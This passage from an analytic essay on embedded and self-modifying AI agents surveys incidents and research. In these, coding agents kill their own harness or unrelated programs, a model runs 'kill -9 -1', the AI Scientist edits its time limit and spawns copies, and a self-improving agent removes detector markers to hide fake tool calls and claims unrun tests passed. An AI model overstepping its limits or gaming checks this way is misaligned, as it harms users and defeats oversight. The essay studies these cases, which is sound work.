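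The neural network behind such an agent usually runs in a distant data centre, where commands on the user's computer can't reach it, but the agent can damage its harness, its stored notes and its tools. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts the model and the harness as parts of one agent, wherever each of them runs. By that definition, an agent that kills its harness has destroyed part of itself, as in the anvil problem. The agent can recover if the harness saved the conversation, because the user can restart the harness and the model can then read what happened.

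### Killing the wrong process

In 2026, Copilot CLI was helping a user with an application on Windows and needed to stop the running copy before rebuilding it. It killed every process named "node" or "dotnet" that had started in the past three hours, instead of looking up that one program. Copilot CLI itself runs as a node process, and its next two tool calls returned only a brief notice of an interruption. It had done the same thing earlier in the session, with the same result, and it identified what had happened only when the user asked whether it was still there.

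The agent's instructions allowed it to kill processes only by their individual process IDs, never by name. It followed the wording of this rule by passing IDs to the kill command, but it got those IDs by filtering processes by name. It is unclear exactly what died. According to the bug report, it was the node process that runs Copilot CLI, a dotnet process beneath it, or both. If the entire harness had died, nothing would have been left to return an error message, so either part of it survived or something restarted it.

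This is about as close as reports from ordinary use come to an agent dropping an anvil on itself. It is weak evidence of a Cartesian blind spot, though, because Copilot CLI showed no sign of having considered the effect on other programs either. Its command would have killed any recent node or dotnet process, including other work the user had open, and it suppressed error messages. Ordinary carelessness explains this well, and the command hit the agent's own harness only because the harness happened to match the filter.

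The agent may also have lacked information. The rule in its instructions, as quoted in the bug report, does not identify the harness as a node process or give its process number. The agent could have found the number by tracing which process had started its shell, but nothing prompted it to look. The notice it received after the first accident did not include the cause, which is probably why the accident happened again.

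After the user pointed out the problem, the agent worked out the cause. It seems to have written the bug report itself, in the first person, and among other fixes it proposed that the harness trace its own chain of parent processes and refuse any kill command that targets one of them. So the agent could represent the fact that its own program was among the targets, but it didn't use this knowledge when it wrote the command, much as the models in Berglund and colleagues' chatbot experiment could train on a description and still not act on it.

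Other coding agents have had similar accidents. A user of Google's Antigravity reported that its agent crashed the application by killing every process named "node". *Background process termination crashes Claude Code in Docker containers* describes a crash with a different cause. When Claude Code runs inside a container, an isolated environment for software, stopping a background program can kill Claude Code too, whether Claude or the user stops it. The command can be sensible and aimed at the right program, and the agent has no obvious way to foresee the crash. Users can avoid it by starting the background program in a separate session, but Claude Code then can't monitor the program.

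Agents also harm other programs. In *Agent YOLO mode gone wild*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes letting its agent run tests without asking for approval. The agent concluded that Visual Studio, a separate program, was getting in the way, and killed it. Another Cursor thread, *IDE bug. Agent is waiting sandbox response?*, shows that after a kill command, the killed processes can delay the harness's signal that the command has finished, so the agent keeps waiting after it is over.

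OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more drastic attempt by an internal model, which found many stuck file searches on its machine and couldn't enter a command without it hanging. The model then ran `kill -9 -1`, but the command timed out without taking effect. Schmalbach's *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* explains that this command kills every process the agent has permission to kill, except the system's first process and the one that sends the signal. The killed processes get no chance to save their work.

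OpenAI does not report where the agent's harness was running, so we can't tell whether the command would have stopped the agent. The model might also have chosen the command with full understanding of its effects. People restart a frozen computer knowing that they will lose their session, and an agent with an excellent self-model could make the same choice. Observers would need to know what the model expected to happen to tell whether it had overlooked the risk to itself.

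None of these reports gives a failure rate. Schmalbach points out that OpenAI did not publish how often such incidents occurred, and users report only the accidents they notice. They quickly notice when an agent stops responding, but they may not notice when it shuts down an unrelated program in the background. Bug reports may therefore exaggerate how often agents shut down themselves rather than other programs.

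Developers can prevent these accidents without improving the agent's understanding of itself. An earlier version of Copilot CLI tried to block kill commands, but a user building an operating system complained that it also blocked text that only mentioned them. Schmalbach recommends giving each agent its own restricted account and having a separate supervisor restart stuck jobs, so that the agent cannot kill anything outside its own task.

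A harness can also include an explanation when it blocks a command. According to Anthropic's (2026) release notes for Claude Code, some unattended sessions now reject dangerous deletion commands immediately and give the model a hint about how to rewrite them. Copilot CLI lacked this kind of information, though the danger there was different.

### Changing code on purpose

An early example of an agent trying to edit its own limits came in 2024 from the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that used language models to propose, run and write up machine learning experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, so it had at least detected the limit. In another run, it wrote an experiment script that launched a new copy of itself, and each copy launched another until someone intervened.

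Neither case requires much of a self-model. To extend a time limit, the system only had to recognize that a number in the code was stopping the script. The script that relaunched itself was part of an experiment, not the program that directed the AI Scientist. Human programmers also write programs that multiply out of control. The system evidently failed to predict what its code would do, but it could have made the same mistake with someone else's code.

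The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a clearer case, because its designers built it to rewrite its own harness. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a program Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that would change its own code only after proving that the change was useful. Such proofs are not feasible for most real software. A new testing tool, for example, might help one agent and confuse another. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces the proof with an experiment.

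Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed parameters and a simple harness. The harness has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
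2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included adding more precise editing tools, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The changes also helped a newer model. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with the final harness, compared with 19% with the original one.

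An agent in this system can easily cripple itself. If it breaks the tool it uses to edit files, it can't repair the tool or solve programming tasks. But the parent's code stays in the archive, so the damage is limited to the new agent. Simulation lets a robot learn about anvils in the same way. The parent doesn't need to predict correctly what a change will do to an agent like itself, because tests on the new agent show the effect.

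Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the archive, so that the system always built on the latest version that could still edit code. It then made very little progress on SWE-bench, because one poor change made later improvements harder. The agents evidently could not foresee the effects of their changes well enough to do without the archive. This is a limit on their self-models, but software engineers also run tests because they can't predict exactly what their changes will do. Nobody asked the agents to predict the effects of the same changes on another agent's harness, so the experiment provides no evidence that agents find effects on themselves harder to predict.

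Two of the agents tried to make file editing more precise. One added edits to single lines and fragments of text, with a check that cancelled an edit if it altered the file too much. The other added a command that replaced a passage of text only if it occurred exactly once. A series of later improvements built on the second agent. Zhang and colleagues note that different versions of the same feature can lead to very different performance, which is a reason to keep several lines of descent.

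Dong and colleagues propose a strict test of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the process that improves it. The changed process must produce better improvements than the original process would have. One comparison in *Darwin Gödel Machine* comes close to this test. When the original agent made all the changes, scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while agents that inherited earlier improvements kept improving. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

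Later systems have relaxed some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. An agent that edits a tool it is currently using has less protection against a bad edit than one that produces a separate copy, unless its harness keeps a backup.

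This work favours the artifact view on whether agents can improve themselves in practice. The agents repaired their own code like any other software, and no one had to solve the theoretical problems of self-reference first. But passing the tests guarantees only that an agent does well on them, so it does little to answer Yudkowsky's worry about programs that modify themselves.

For example, in one of the system's own experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes responded to very long prompts by writing out an imaginary tool call and result. It once reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues asked their system to fix this. To detect it, they had the harness add special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

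After 150 rounds, one agent had a score of 1.67 out of 2 and another had a perfect 2. The second had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. With no markers to copy, the model could invent tool calls without the detector flagging them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more frequent when agents could read it.

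That difference suggests that some agents used what they knew about the scoring. It doesn't establish that this one did, because the archive keeps any working agent and favours high scorers, whatever reasoning produced them. An agent that deleted the markers while tidying its logs would have scored as well as one that deleted them because it understood their purpose.

### Memories that change later behaviour

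Killing a process has an immediate effect. What an agent writes down may not affect it until much later, when the harness puts the note back into its prompt. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied how agents that learn from their own work can drift into harmful behaviour, which they call *misevolution*. They describe an agent's development with the formula:

$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

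Here θ (theta) stands for the parts of the agent that can change, which are its model, memory, tools and workflow. The record of its latest task is τ (tau), the feedback is r, and the rule f turns these into the next version of the agent.

The rule f need not involve any decision by the agent. In the usual memory design, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the agent's successful conversations are stored, and the harness later retrieves those that resemble the new request. In other designs, the agent writes a summary of what it has learned, or a separate search program changes how the harness uses the model.

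Shao and colleagues tested several such arrangements without changing the model's parameters. They then added a short caution to the prompt, for instance that memories were for reference only and that the agent had to decide independently. The table shows the results.

| What changed | What they measured | Before | After | After, with a caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's notes on strategy | Refused to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
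| The same notes | Wrote harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance | Served the rating instead of the people affected | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| The workflow for writing code | Refused to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the third row, the memories linked certain actions to good feedback. A customer service agent might learn that refunds earn high ratings and start offering them to people who hadn't asked. In one medical case, the agent's memories linked reassurance to good feedback, and the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. None of the seven models tested made such choices without the memories.

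The change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, then collapsed shortly after the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it shows that one incident can have this effect, but not how often.

In the whisky game, by contrast, the rules that Gallego's models wrote for themselves improved their play, because their feedback included the harm from the drink, which lowered the score in the same game. An unnecessary refund pleases the customer but costs the company money, and the agent's memory contains only the customer's rating. An agent's notes to itself can therefore correct a mistake or entrench it, depending on whether they include the harm it causes.

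The simpler explanation for these results is that the models relied too much on whatever examples they read. A blind spot about the self is a poor explanation, because Shao and colleagues wrote the past cases by hand for the main test of the third kind. The models had not created the memories that misled them, so the effect evidently doesn't depend on an agent failing to foresee how its own notes will affect it. The caution reduced the problem but did not remove it, so the models could judge the examples critically to some extent but often did not.

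The change in workflow is even less likely to reflect a faulty self-model. Over 20 rounds, a search program looked for the workflow that performed best at ordinary coding. In the winning workflow, the model wrote three answers and then chose among them. When the request was harmful, it tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous. The model never had to decide whether to adopt the new workflow, so it had no reason to predict what it would do.

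Tools are a better test, because agents decide how to build and use them. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could save any tool it made. The second was similar but riskier. For example, the new archive might contain a file named so that unpacking it would overwrite part of the operating system. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of these cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check.

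These agents did not foresee how a tool they had made would behave in a new situation. They were also careless with other people's code. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time, but 69% of the time when the prompt told it to check whether a project was safe. The two tests are too different to compare their rates directly, but together they suggest that agents generally fail to check code and that a reminder can partly correct this.

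### Agents that edit their own instructions

Agents in everyday use now change their standing instructions as well as their memories. Persistent personal assistants such as OpenClaw keep these instructions in text files they can edit. If such an assistant adds a bad rule, it will read that rule as an instruction in later sessions, when the conversation that led to it may no longer be in the prompt. The caution that helped in the memory experiments would be harder to apply here, because an agent is supposed to follow its instructions, not just consult them.

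Claude Code can also write "mods", which are add-ons that alter the harness. For example, a mod can rewrite the prompt of another agent that Claude Code is about to start. According to Anthropic's release notes, since 9 November 2026 the mods that Claude writes have turned on without the user's approval in two modes where it makes few or no permission requests. A mod's tool calls also run without a permission prompt, even if the user has asked to approve such calls.

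Other parts of the harness have more protection. Claude Code's file tools need a person's approval to edit a user's settings and, since 30 October, to edit the local copy of settings that an organization manages centrally. The developers have in effect divided the agent into parts it may change freely and parts it may change only with approval. This protection depends on people anticipating which changes matter, not on how well the model understands itself. Any outright ban that the user or organization has set still applies to a mod, but someone has to think of the ban before the agent writes the mod.

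## What happens when an agent's reward depends on its own learning?

Designers usually try to keep an agent's reward independent of its internal workings, and they count it as a failure if the agent edits its own scoring program. Curiosity-driven agents are an exception, because their designers reward them for a fact about themselves, such as how badly they predict the world or how quickly they are improving.

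They do this because many tasks offer rewards too rarely for an agent to learn from them. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps between some rewards, so an agent that tries moves at random seldom finds one. Designers therefore add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent's own software calculates, to the *extrinsic reward* that comes from the task:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{e}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{i}}$$

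The number β (beta) sets how much curiosity counts.

### Three measures of curiosity

The simplest intrinsic reward is *prediction error*. The agent has a world model f, a network that predicts the next observation from the current observation x and the action a. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for the squared error of this prediction:

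$$r_t^{\text{i}} = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here φ (phi) condenses an image into a shorter list of numbers, so small irrelevant details don't dominate the error. A large error usually means the agent has seen little of this part of the world.

A second measure is *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error over time. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity*, identified it with "fun". The version in Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, compares the world model before and after an update, on the same stretch of recent experience D. In simplified notation:

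$$r_t^{\text{i}} = L(\theta_{\text{old}}; D) - L(\theta_{\text{new}}; D)$$

L is the total prediction error and θ stands for the world model's parameters.

The third measure, *information gain*, requires a world model that gives a probability to each possible setting of its parameters. The reward is the amount by which a new observation changes these probabilities. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, wrote it as:

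$$r_t^{\text{i}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta \mid \xi_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid \xi_t)\,\big]$$

ξ (xi) is the history so far, and s is the state the agent reaches. D_KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero if the observation changes nothing.

### A reward that shifts as the agent learns

All three rewards change even if the world stays the same. An agent may get a large reward the first time it visits a room and almost none the hundredth time, because its world model has learned the room by then. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the state of the environment and the agent's action. Here it also depends on the state of the world model, which the agent usually can't observe.

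Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, compare a reward that changes as the agent learns to one that differs between odd and even turns when the agent can't see the turn number. No fixed rule from observations to actions can be the best policy for such a task. They address this by adding the missing information to the agent's observations. For example, if the intrinsic reward for a place depends on how often the agent has been there, they add the record of past visits. This improved exploration with several kinds of intrinsic reward. It is harder when the reward depends on a neural network, because the missing information is then the network's parameters, and there may be millions of them.

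A complete description of the task therefore has to include part of the learner. This is a mild form of embeddedness that AIXI could represent. The world model's parameters follow from what the agent has seen and done, so a program that receives the agent's actions and generates its observations could also train the world model and calculate the reward. Designers can treat the world model as part of the environment and leave only the policy outside it. This description would still omit an anvil that damages the policy.

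### The noisy television

The choice of measure matters most when something in the world is random. Suppose a room contains a light switch and a television. Pressing the switch always turns the light on, which we write as 1. The television shows a single pixel, which is white (1) or black (0) with equal chances in each frame. The world model starts by predicting 0 for both, and each update moves its prediction halfway to the best possible guess, which is 1 for the light and 0.5 for the pixel. If it predicts p for the pixel, its average squared error is:

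$$\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 = 0.25 + (p - 0.5)^2$$

The error can't fall below 0.25, however long the agent watches:

| Updates | Switch: error | Switch: progress | Television: error | Television: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | – | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.313 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.266 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.254 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.251 | 0.003 |

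After a single update, an agent rewarded for prediction error is better off with the television, and it continues to receive a reward of about 0.25 per frame forever. Learning progress and information gain on the television both fall to zero. For an ideal learner estimating how often the pixel is white, the expected information gain from the nth frame is roughly 1/(2n), or 0.005 for the hundredth.

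Real learners may not settle so neatly. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) points out that a learner whose updates never shrink "will forever chase the noise". If its reward is the change in its own parameters, it will keep getting reward from the television. A learner that makes smaller updates when there is nothing new to learn from the data will stop getting this reward. Whether an agent gets stuck therefore depends partly on how well it learns.

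According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared soon after Schmidhuber first proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and the first suggested solution was to reward learning progress instead. But learning progress took a lot of computation to measure in large networks, so many researchers kept using prediction error.

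Rewarding an agent in a way that depends on its own learning often works well. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments on curiosity alone, and one version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. To test the television problem, they put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed the agent's progress towards the goal, though with enough training it sometimes learned to get there consistently.

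These agents also tended to avoid dying, though they had no understanding of what death does to an agent. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so dying brought them little reward. In another experiment, two curious agents playing Pong kept their rallies going so long that they reached a limit of the emulator, the program running the game. The emulator then began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to their actions.

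### Random network distillation

Much of the same team tried to remove the television's appeal in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). They gave a network f random parameters, froze it, and trained a second network to predict its output for each observation x:

$$r^{\text{i}} = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The frozen network always gives the same output for the same image, so the second network has no randomness to predict. It makes large errors only on images unlike those it has trained on.

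This agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 2,497 for an agent without an intrinsic reward. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting what would happen next scored only 400 and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last move instead of the new one, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in. Its unreliable control of its own body kept producing prediction errors, as a television would.

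The method had limits. Once the agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often took risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stayed interesting to the agent because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience. Curiosity thus led this agent to risk death, though it led another to avoid dying. The agent also rarely saved keys for the last two doors of the first level, which required giving up easy rewards much earlier.

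### Networks that predict their own errors

An agent that seeks out its own errors can benefit from predicting where it will make them. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with a second network, called a *self-model*, that makes this prediction. The agent moved around a simulated room and could push nearby objects. Its world model took images from before and after an action and predicted what the action had been. The self-model took the current view and a proposed action, and predicted how large the world model's errors would be over the next several steps.

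The self-model gave a probability p to each possible size of error c at each future step i. The agent added up the expected errors and favoured actions with a high total:

$$\sigma(a) = \sum_i \sum_c c\, p_i(c), \qquad \pi(a) \propto e^{\beta \sigma(a)}$$

The agent first learned to predict its own movements. Its prediction errors then rose because it had started to approach objects and push them around. When the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent later gathered two objects and played with both, but it did not do this when the self-model predicted only 5 steps ahead. The table compares the agent with one that had the same kind of world model but acted at random.

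| | Random actions | Actions chosen with the self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Time with an object in view and within reach | 0.40% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy in working out the force applied to an object | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy in recognizing which of 16 shapes was in view | 12.3% | 28.5% |

Choosing actions this way clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show that a separate self-model was necessary. The agents in the two studies by Burda and colleagues had no such network, but their learning method estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. For a curious agent, this amounts to a forecast of its own future errors. Some of the play may also have been a version of the television problem. When the agent presses an object into the floor, the object stays still however hard the agent pushes, so the world model can't infer the force. Haber and colleagues acknowledge that they may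 not have solved this problem.

The self-model also avoids the infinite regress that worried Maxwell. It predicts the world model's errors and doesn't need to predict its own, because the reward depends only on the world model.

More recent systems use a similar component to measure learning progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trained a second network g to predict the error that the previous version of the world model would have made. The reward is this prediction minus the current version's actual error ε (epsilon):

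$$r_t^{\text{i}} = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

On random images, the reward fell to almost zero after about 150 steps. In another test, an agent had to explore the possible positions and speeds of a car in a valley. When Hou and colleagues added an action that froze the car and produced random observations, their agent explored 12% less than before, while six rival methods explored 33% to 86% less. Without the noise, however, four of the rivals explored more than their agent did.

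Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, applied the idea to an agent built from a small language model, which learned to follow instructions such as growing a plant or an animal in a text game. About 80% of its 25,000 possible goals were impossible, so the agent could easily waste its practice. The researchers trained a second copy of the model to estimate the agent's chance of success at each goal, and the agent then practised mainly the goals where this estimate had recently changed. The agent reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. No other method did this unless experts first sorted the goals into groups. For goals the agent had never practised, the estimates were wrong by 11 percentage points on average.

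By contrast, the much larger coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident, but they had no special training in predicting their own success, and their tasks were far harder than the text game. Gaven and colleagues also found training more stable when the agent and the estimator had separate adjustable parameters, although both started from the same model. Hubinger had expected training to merge an agent's self-model with the rest of its machinery, but in this case keeping them partly separate worked better.

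These systems support the artifact view on a narrow point. When the reward depended on the learner itself, engineers handled it by training another network, without a general theory of embedded agents. But they chose in advance which fact about the agent the network should predict, and they supplied plenty of examples. The networks learned about errors and success rates, but they didn't learn what would happen if someone damaged the computer they ran on.

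### Curiosity in language models

Reinforcement learning can make language models repeat a narrow set of reasoning patterns, so researchers have begun to give them intrinsic rewards too. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rewards a model when a small network fails to predict the internal representation of its text, and the reward shrinks as that network learns. *Count Counts* (2025) instead bases the reward on an estimate of how often the model has produced similar reasoning, and reports better results on difficult reasoning problems.

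A novelty bonus can distract a model from getting the right answer. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) therefore adds the bonus only after the training program has compared the model's attempts by their results, so that novelty doesn't affect the comparison.

*CDE* (2025) takes its curiosity signals from the language model and from the network that estimates the model's future reward. The method improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the paper also reports a "calibration collapse", in which the model's confidence became a poor guide to whether it was right. The paper suggests that training that rewards only correct final answers may be the cause. An intrinsic reward based on a model's own uncertainty can therefore become less useful if other parts of the training make that uncertainty less informative.

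### Can an agent profit from forgetting?

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward if its world model stays ignorant. The agents described above can exploit this only to a limited extent, because a separate program trains the world model on whatever the agent experiences. The policy can't switch off this training, but it can choose experiences from which the world model learns little, as it does when the agent watches the television.

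With learning progress, the answer depends on how designers count losses. Suppose an agent has reduced its error on some task from 0.9 to 0.1. It then forgets the task completely and learns it again:

| How the reward counts changes | Forgetting | Relearning | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains minus losses | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Gains only | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Size of the change in either direction | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

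In the first row, the total reward over any period is the error at the start minus the error at the end, so an agent gains nothing by raising its error and then lowering it again. If later rewards count for less, it loses reward overall, because the penalty for raising the error comes before the reward for lowering it. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) rewards a chatbot for learning about its user. It relies on the related result that a bonus based only on the change in some measure of the agent's state can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

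Gaven and colleagues deliberately use the rule in the third row, which gives the most reward for forgetting, to make the agent return to skills it is losing. *CURIOUS* (2018) shows this in an agent that learned to reach for, push and lift cubes. When it forgot one skill while practising others, its measure of learning progress for that skill rose, and it went back to practising it. Gaven and colleagues' agent is unlikely to forget on purpose, because it chooses goals by how much its success has recently changed and does not plan how to cause further changes.

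An agent that planned ahead and controlled its own memory would have more opportunity to gain reward by forgetting things and relearning them. Csaky proposes agents whose memory and parameters are part of the state they act on. The reward is gains minus losses, measured only on the most recent stretch of experience, so forgetting older material doesn't lower the reward at the time, and relearning it later can raise it. The reward also includes a penalty for keeping memories, which gives the agent another incentive to forget. The paper proposes experiments but reports none, so it is unclear whether a trained agent would learn to do this.

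Researchers have observed accidental forgetting that raised an agent's reward. In *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with random network distillation on a James Bond game. Every attempt began with the same screen, so the reward for seeing it should have fallen steadily, but it rose. As the agent improved, it survived longer and saw more of the game between starts, and the network forgot what it had learned about the opening.

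Even slight forgetting can ruin exploration. In a simpler game, Hwang and colleagues rewarded an agent for going to places it had rarely visited, and made its record of past visits fade by 0.1% at each iteration. Its score fell from about 0.6 to almost zero. To counter forgetting in the prediction networks, they saved the network when the agent entered unfamiliar territory, started a new one, and reloaded the old one when the agent returned.

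They trace the forgetting to the order in which the agent saw the game, not to any choice it made. But training could still reinforce forgetting if some routes through a game happened to make the network forget and the extra reward arrived soon enough for training to credit those routes.

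## Do the difficulties grow as agents persist, keep learning and run their own infrastructure?

The Cartesian picture is nearly accurate for a language model that answers one question and stops. The model receives text and returns text, and nothing it writes changes its parameters. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, point out that it also keeps no record between exchanges, so whatever it seems to remember is text that a person or program has put back into its prompt. If an agent kills its own harness during a short session, the user restarts it and usually loses little.

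A defender of the obstacle view can accept all this and still expect trouble. Agents now run for longer, some researchers want them to keep learning after release, and AI companies use them to maintain the systems that train and run models. Each change gives an agent's actions new ways to affect the agent itself, but the changes can occur separately. An agent could run for weeks without learning anything, and one that runs for only ten minutes could still break its own server.

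### Agents that run for days

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks in March 2024 that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take people 12 hours. An agent on a long job may produce more text than its model can read at once. If the job lasts for days, the agent may also have to restart, work alongside copies of itself, or continue under a newer model. These events preserve different parts of the agent:

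| Event | What carries over | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The record outgrows the prompt | The model and its files | The harness cuts or summarizes older parts of the record |
| Restart | The model and whatever the harness saved | Running programs stop, and unsaved work disappears |
| Copying | The model and the record so far | The copies' records diverge |
| Upgrade | Notes, files and tools | A different model reads them |

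AIXI never has to plan for losing part of its history, because its formula gives it the whole history at every step. A real agent that assumed it would always have its full history would see no reason to write down why it had rejected a design, and might adopt that design after the harness trimmed the record. Perrier and Bennett warn that an agent with an incomplete or altered history may lose or reverse its earlier decisions. After an upgrade, the notes survive but a different network interprets them, and the old model's behavior may not reliably predict how the new one will read its instructions.

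Running many copies of a model makes it harder to say which predictions are about the agent itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Many of them presumably ran the same model. Before an agent stops a process that looks idle, it may need to know whether the process belongs to another copy in the middle of a job, and it can't work that out just from knowing how their shared model behaves.

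*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) notes that a long-lived agent may also gain access to more or cheaper computing power, and may use it badly if its way of computing is fixed. The paper suggests letting agents control more than how often they make decisions, as long as the computation used for this control is counted too. This is a practical version of Soares's heat-sensitive prize box, because deciding how much to compute also takes computation.

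Longer runs also create more opportunities for accidents. If an agent has a probability p of disabling itself in any given hour, its chance of doing so at least once in n hours is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1%. The chance of at least one accident is then about 1.2% over 12 hours, 15% over a week and 51% over 30 days, even though the agent understands itself no worse on the last day than on the first. More accidents on longer jobs would therefore be a practical problem, but they would be evidence of a worsening self-model only if the hourly rate also rose.

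### Learning that never stops

While a model's parameters stay fixed, its future behaviour depends only on what it will read and on chance. If it keeps learning, its behaviour also depends on how its present actions change it. Let θ (theta) be the parameters, a the action, o the observation that follows, and U the learning rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, a_t, o_t), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\theta_{t+1}}$$

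When an agent keeps learning, its current action helps determine the network that will choose the next one. To compare two actions properly, the agent would have to predict how each would change its later choices. The whisky in the gridworld posed the same problem, but only one square had this effect.

The main argument for building such agents anyway is the *big world hypothesis* of Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's interview with both, Sutton states it as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent. He considers this obvious because the world contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to use rough approximations that suit the part of the world it is in, and revise them when it encounters another part. No simulation made in advance would capture everything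 the agent needs, such as the wear in a robot's own motors.

Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarizes a talk in which Javed argued, more specifically, that for many problems the agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. He said that methods that work well for networks with more parameters than they need can fail under these conditions, and recommended algorithms that learn continually and need little computation. Sutton and Javed have since founded a company to build agents that keep learning, so they have a stake in the argument.

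The hypothesis is about size, and an agent outside its world could also be too small to model it fully. An agent inside its world always has this problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with Emmy, their example of an embedded agent. According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a fully detailed model of the world would have to include the agent in full detail, so the agent's self-model would have to be as big as the agent.

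*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, by Alex Lewandowski and colleagues, turns this into a learning problem. Earlier researchers limited agents by hand, for instance by capping their memory, but such limits are somewhat arbitrary and restrict the benefits of a bigger network. Lewandowski and colleagues instead place the agent inside an environment that can run any program, where each small region changes according to its neighbours. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of the eight cells around it. An agent in such a world is a pattern of finitely many cells. Some carry its input, some its output, and the rest its internal state, including anything it has learned. An agent of any size is unable to produce some behaviours.

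They also prove that the textbook loop between agent and environment still describes the agent correctly over a given period if the agent's inputs account for everything that can affect its internal cells during that period. Damage then seems to count as another input, and the agent's "policy" includes whatever the damage does to the agent. So the textbook description can still fit an embedded agent, but the environment can change a policy in this sense.

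### Measuring the ability to keep adapting

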